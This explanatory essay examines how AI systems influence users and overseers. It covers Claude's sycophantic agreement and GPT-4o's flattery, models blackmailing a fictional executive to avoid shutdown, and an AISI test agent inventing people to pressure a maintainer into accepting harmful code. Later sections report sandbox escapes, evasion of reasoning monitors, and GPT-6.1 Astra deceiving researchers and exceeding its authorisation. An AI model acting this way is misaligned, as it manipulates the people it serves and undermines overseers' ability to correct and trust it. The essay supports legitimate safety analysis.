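*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such records, examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for signs of "disempowerment", meaning that people were losing control over their own beliefs and decisions. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the company supplied both the conversations and the models that rated them.

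By their definition, a conversation can disempower someone by giving her false beliefs, replacing her own sense of right and wrong with the chatbot's, or leading her to do things that don't reflect her values. For example, a woman whose relationship is going badly might ask Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. Claude might say he is, though it has heard only her side. It might tell her that protecting herself matters more than talking things through, or write an angry message that she sends unchanged.

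To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those where distortion was unlikely, such as requests for computer code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then used written definitions to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of distortion. For instance, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming someone's delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

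People seldom state their deepest values to a chatbot, so these ratings measure only whether a conversation could have caused distortion. When the rating was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that it had, such as a user expressing regret about sending a message that Claude had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
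| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Of the conversations rated moderate or severe, about one in ten of those about beliefs and one in 50 of those about actions contained such signs. The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

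About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

These rates are rough. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, two raters who picked levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. Mistakes matter most for the rarest cases. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe rate for beliefs.

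The results include some visible mistakes. Opus flagged 539 conversations in which users seemed to treat Claude as an authority over them, but in the second most common pattern among these, users made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The study is good evidence that severe cases occur and are a small share of conversations, but it does not establish the exact share.

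### Guesses about absent people

When Claude risked giving people false beliefs, the beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Users wanted to know whether a man loved them or what a former partner was planning. Opus followed written definitions that give "She definitely wants you" as an example of an answer that claims far too much.

A machine may influence people by reading minds badly. Claude knew the man in question only from one person's account. It did not need much insight into the user either, because its most common problem was agreeing with what she already believed. The next most common was false precision, such as putting a percentage on something nobody could know. Claude rarely invented facts outright.

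Conversations could still escalate when Claude agreed with users. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The users treated each reply as proof and added to the story. In another group, Claude wrote romantic messages for people to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, sometimes over more than 50 exchanges. Some people who sent these messages later said things like "it wasn't me" and regretted sending them.

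Anthropic stresses in its own summary of the research that users were not passive victims of manipulation. They asked for verdicts and scripts and seldom objected to what they got. Nothing in the study suggests that Claude was pursuing an aim of its own. But some people evidently hand over decisions without any pressure, so a misaligned machine could steer those decisions when asked, without having to persuade them of anything.

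The definitions treat writing code as a purely technical use of Claude, which counts as no distortion. An engineer who approved every change that Claude proposed to a safety system would probably not be counted in these figures, so the low rate in software conversations does not show that engineers keep their own judgement.

### Why users' ratings miss the problem

Claude users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

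Users' ratings fell below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but stayed above average when they had come to believe something false. A company that relied on ratings would therefore miss these false beliefs, and training on users' approval could make them more common.

Anthropic's training may not correct this. During training, a preference model scores Claude's answers in place of human judges. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that gave Claude an opening to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best. The answers it chose were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random. Anthropic also says that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they may miss a pattern that builds gradually.

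The study can't show that Claude caused any of the false beliefs. A man who tells Claude that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and might have kept believing it without Claude. Users in distress had more of these conversations, but distress could have led them both to Claude and to the belief. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow anyone over time.

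The same difficulty applies to the trend. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the group of people who rate conversations may have changed. As models improve, fewer people complain about faulty code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

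To establish a cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that questions them, and follow them for some weeks. Sharma and colleagues cite one randomised trial of a related question, in which Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice but are no better off for it in the long run. This is evidence that chatbots influence what people do, but not that they lead many people into delusion.

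### The flattering update

OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a long time the main model in ChatGPT, twice affected the company's decisions. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to the model, finishing the next day. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

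OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the update passed its checks. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward that had limited flattery. When OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, they seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the users' approval, and later called this "the wrong call".

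The GPT-4o update is a modest example of a machine influencing the people who control it. OpenAI's managers used people's reactions as evidence of the model's quality, and flattery improves those reactions. There is no reason to think that GPT-4o intended this, and it did not have to read anyone in particular, since most people like praise. The managers found out within days because the flattery was so heavy that users noticed it. If it had been subtler, the same approval might have kept the update in place for much longer.

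### The model that users wanted back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had an understanding that felt human. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints filled Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit.

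OpenAI began to reverse its removal of GPT-4o almost at once. Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reproduces a post from 8 August in which Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of the model's features and said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would be able to choose it again. Reports differ on when GPT-4o returned because Altman announced the return in stages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) cites his post of 12 August. By then, according to VentureBeat, all paying users were getting the model back as a standard option, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

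OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using it until 3 April in assistants they had built themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports the company's explanation that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. That figure understates its popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers.

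The simplest explanation of the August reversal is that customers influenced OpenAI. Customers can change a company's decision without its product manipulating anyone, as when Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe in 1985 after less than three months of complaints. GPT-4o's users could cancel their subscriptions, and some did. Some also had practical reasons to want the model back. OpenAI says they needed more time to move creative work to another model.

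But customers were also attached to GPT-4o because of how it had treated them. OpenAI had trained its models partly on users' approval, which gave GPT-4o a warm manner that some people came to depend on. In this sense, GPT-4o influenced OpenAI through its users, though there is no sign that it was trying to stay in use. Measuring how much this manner contributed to the protest would require knowing how many people would have objected to losing an equally capable but colder model.

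OpenAI could still switch GPT-4o off, but the protest made that harder, and the model stayed in ChatGPT about six months longer than the company had planned. The same could happen with a dangerous model if its users liked it and didn't know it was dangerous. OpenAI might have kept to its plan if it had been removing GPT-4o for safety reasons. It did not bring back the flattering update, which it had withdrawn partly because of worries about users' mental health.

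### Blackmail at an invented company

GPT-4o's influence did not depend on any plan. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models did plan to influence the person who was about to replace them. Each model was an agent handling email at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle intended to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

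The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, and many threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The models often wrote out their reasoning first, including an acknowledgement that blackmail was wrong.

The setting was very artificial, as the researchers acknowledged. They put the threat and the secret close together in a small set of emails and left the agent few other ways to prevent its replacement. In real office email, the affair would be one detail among thousands. A model trained on many stories might also treat a secret mentioned early as a hint about what should happen next.

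To find out whether the models were just playing along, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only acting out a story it knew to be fictional, and it also means that a model that recognises tests may look safer than it is.

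The experiment is weak evidence about mind reading. The model only had to work out that Kyle would not want his wife to learn of the affair, which almost any adult could do. The experiment also did not measure influence, because Kyle was fictional and could not give in. A real executive might have given in, or he might have shut the model down at once. Blackmail makes the machine's goal plain to the person who can shut it down, which a skilled manipulator would try to avoid.

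Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic has reported that none of its main Claude models since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in it. Better training probably explains part of the improvement. But by then descriptions of the test were widely available online, and newer models are better at recognizing when researchers are testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two weeks before Haiku 4.5, often remarked that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to such remarks, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

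### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026, a newer Anthropic model tried to deceive real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted on the open internet between 25 and 28 July.

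AISI had run its two test networks 122 times with seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs were not independent, so the table does not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about one time in five. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents working on the same task found and used them.

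That agent was trying to get harmful code into a real, publicly used software project. It looked into the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

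The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only on an isolated system, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, its security team noticed unusual data traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The comparison is a good one because the agent was doing what AISI had asked, solving the challenge, by means AISI had not thought to forbid; it was not trying to avoid being switched off.

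AISI made the incident more likely by giving the agents internet access and turning off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also acted outside their permitted limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) introduced the news on 5 August with the words "It happened again", because OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed incidents of their own. Both companies then paused some of their work.

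The maintainer was in much the same position as the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games, except that he did not know he was in a contest. His refusal is better evidence than the games of how a real gatekeeper behaves, but it is only one case.

People have succeeded with similar methods. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a small program that many computers rely on. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, complained that its only maintainer was too slow and needed help. He eventually shared control of the project with Jia Tan, who added a hidden way into other people's computers in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance after noticing that his logins were taking half a second too long.

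Unlike Jia Tan, who was patient and had a long record of good work, the agent had three days. A more persistent agent could build a similar record with many projects at once. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being watchful.

It is unclear how well the agent understood the maintainer. It researched him and changed its story when people became suspicious, as though it could anticipate what they would think. It may have misjudged him, or it may have understood him perfectly and still had no way to succeed, because someone who always examines code before accepting it will reject harmful code no matter who recommends it.

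### Reading, influence and who stopped it

The cases differ in whether the machine understood the people it dealt with and in whether it influenced them:

| Case | How well the machine read people | Whether influence followed | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's users (2025) | Made overconfident guesses about absent people and mostly agreed with users | Some users acted on its answers, but might have done so anyway | Often nobody |
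| Flattering update to GPT-4o (April 2025) | Gave most people what they like | Yes, users' approval led OpenAI to release it | OpenAI, within days |
| Return of GPT-4o (August 2025) | Made some users feel understood, but nobody measured its accuracy | Yes, through customers' protests | OpenAI, six months later |
| Simulated company (2025) | Spotted an obvious weakness | Not tested | Nobody, since the target was fictional |
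| AISI's tests (July 2026) | Researched its target, with unclear results | No | The maintainer, then AISI |

Both clear cases of influence involve GPT-4o, which pleased a very large number of people without targeting anyone in particular. The agent that chose a target and studied him failed to influence him. These cases fit the experiments in which general methods of persuasion worked better than knowledge of the individual. They also suggest that a machine today is most likely to influence a company through its customers, whom no security team is watching.

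Five cases can't establish a pattern, though, and these five are not a fair sample, because people hear about manipulation mainly when it fails or when someone regrets it. If an agent had read its overseer well and talked her into giving it more access, she would probably think she had made a sensible decision, and nobody would report an incident. AISI learned of the deception only when it investigated the unusual network traffic. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

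## Expert judgement, law and company practice

Incident records leave out manipulation that nobody notices, so they can't show whether people would stay in control of a machine that reads minds much better than they do. Experts' forecasts may provide some of the missing evidence. It also matters whether governments and companies have restrained AI systems when they had reason to, because a machine could escape control without outwitting anyone if people never tried to stop it.

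### What experts expect

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They found that, in experiments, AI-written messages can change people's beliefs about as well as human-written ones, and that people have used AI to manipulate others in the real world, though not yet widely. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving at some of them, such as working without supervision. They noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

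The report came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Hackenburg and colleagues had not yet finished the experiments in which AI beat debaters and canvassers, so the report's finding that AI only matches people at persuasion is out of date.

The report classes manipulation as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A machine that manipulated its own overseers would belong in both categories, and specialists in each risk could easily leave it to specialists in the other. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, which suggests that its contributors do not think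 anyone can measure the risk well yet.

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they had invited. They asked one group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%. Another group, asked about the same outcome from future AI advances of any kind, gave a median of 5%. The first median should not be higher than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey shows that many researchers take loss of control seriously, but their percentages are too sensitive to wording to use as estimates.

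In the same survey, 79% said that the manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern. That worry is mostly about what owners might do to the public, and is little evidence of whether a machine could manipulate the engineers in charge of it. On that question, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, surveyed eight researchers for the safety organisation FAR.AI and found that they disagreed widely about how far AI persuasion threatens human control.

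Surveys of the public often use "control" in another sense. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 55% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Someone might say so because she dislikes a bank's software deciding on her loan, and have no view on whether engineers could shut the software down.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans companies from selling or using AI systems that deceive or manipulate people, or influence them without their awareness. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them into one that is likely to cause significant harm. It covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can break it without meaning to. The Act also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social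 or economic situation.

The ban might not apply to the phone shop's agent, even after it used a made-up cancellation fee to frighten a customer into a contract, because paying a few euros more each month may not count as significant harm. Older European consumer law already forbids that kind of lie, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

A separate ban stops employers, schools and universities from using AI to infer the emotions of staff and students, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission, in its guidelines of February 2025, interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and posture, but not from the content of written text. An employer therefore may not use a camera to judge whether an engineer is anxious, but the ban does not stop the employer from using a language model to judge this from her emails. A call centre may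 analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could interpret the ban more broadly.

Laws on brain data have a similar gap. California has treated "neural data" as sensitive personal information since January 2025, which gives people some power to limit how companies use it. But the law covers only measurements of the nervous system and excludes anything a company infers from other information. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete recordings of a former senator's brain. These laws cover direct measurements of the brain and nerves, which people can refuse more easily than other kinds of mind reading.

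European data-protection law goes further for a few traits. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation must get the same protection as a direct statement of it. The advertiser in Harari's Coca-Cola example would therefore normally need his explicit consent. No such rule protects an engineer's fear of being blamed for a failure, which could be more useful to a machine trying to get her to approve something.

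Of these rules, only the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes close to the fourth step of the argument. It lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Its description of harmful manipulation covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and includes both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. Developers who sign the code agree not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

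China has concentrated on chatbots that behave like people. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers from manipulating users' emotions or making psychological control a design goal, and would require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. To protect users, the draft would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service. Providers would therefore have to do a kind of mind reading that the EU forbids employers to do with a camera, and the information they collected would be useful for manipulating users.

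| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | In force since February 2025, with fines possible since August 2025 |
| EU duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary |
| EU's stricter duties for emotion recognition in other settings | Not yet in force |
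| China's rules on human-like services | In force since July 2026 |
| California's protection of neural data | In force since January 2025 |

The AI Act allows fines for breaking its bans of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But fines deter only manipulation that somebody detects. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a president who used a machine to find disloyal officers could probably claim that exemption.

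### Which manipulation companies look for

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. But in September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own framework.

Under OpenAI's original framework, a model would have reached the highest level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI later dropped the category and said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tracked categories as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

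OpenAI's new framework tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. Shifts in public opinion arguably fail that condition, since most of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had faded after ten months. Persuading an engineer to disable a safeguard could meet it, because the harm might follow within minutes. OpenAI's standard therefore gives more reason to track the persuasion of overseers than the persuasion of voters.

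Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't clearly cover manipulation of overseers either, because it describes a person misusing a model to manipulate other people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which refers to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists manipulation under misuse and puts misalignment in a separate section. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, dates that version to 17 April 2026 and criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

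Google DeepMind does at least test manipulation on people. In experiments described in Google DeepMind (2026), researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each participant to a comparison without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that instruction. They then measure attitudes again, along with what participants do, and record how often the model tries to manipulate them and whether it succeeds. In March 2026 the company still called its threshold for manipulation "exploratory".

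Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to the argument for loss of control. It has a category for "high-stakes sabotage", which includes a model manipulating how the company trains its successors or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. The policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people should consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their models won't carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

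### A weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version of 24 February 2026 removed this commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

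Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to wait until it can make a strong case that its own is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have made their models safe, it promises to wait until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay in other situations, such as a race against several close rivals of doubtful safety, when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

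In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise to pause already had an escape clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of capability. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also see a drawback, because a pause would have signalled to everyone that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would alarm people much less.

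Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI was the first company to pause work. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

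In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

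The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs.

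OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

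| When in 2026 | What the company stopped | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Some of OpenAI's frontier training | Escape of an unreleased model | Training resumed by the end of the month |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model's internet access | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised actions and poor reporting | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
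| November | Start of training for Anthropic's next model | Precaution | Anthropic moved the start to January |

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next AI model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones, which gives people some time to examine it first. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was not satisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

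Anthropic probably had no clear lead, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. Anthropic therefore seems to have delayed even though its weakened promise did not require it to. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would still stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

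### How much the stops prove

In 2026, people could still stop AI systems and were sometimes willing to accept losses to do so. This counts against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations can keep control if they make the effort. But the longest of these stops was planned to last weeks, and a dangerous machine would have to stay off for as long as it remained dangerous.

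The stops are much weaker evidence about a machine that reads people far better than people read each other, since no company has had to stop one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people would lose control of such a machine. Companies would very probably be able to stop today's models whether or not people would lose control of that machine. If the chance of seeing these stops was 95% if people would keep control and 90% if they would lose it, her estimate should fall only to about 49%.

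People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it, and in 2026 they often noticed late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its system was responsible. In September, after enquiries from The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Stolen passwords and unusual network traffic leave traces that investigators can find months later, but when a machine persuades an engineer to approve a request, the log shows only that an authorised person approved it.

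Researchers reportedly caught GPT-6.1 Astra trying to deceive them. A model that read minds better might have known what they were looking for. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was harder to check in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and more often left known obstacles out of its reports.

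Executives already have commercial reasons to restart training as soon as they can, so a persuasive machine might only have to convince them that the repairs were good enough. Amodei proposes a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use and release of models whose risks they consider unacceptable. Regulators don't lose revenue when a model stays off, so they should be harder to persuade. But they would still need evidence about the model, and if AI systems had produced most of it, the regulators could be misled in the same way as the company.
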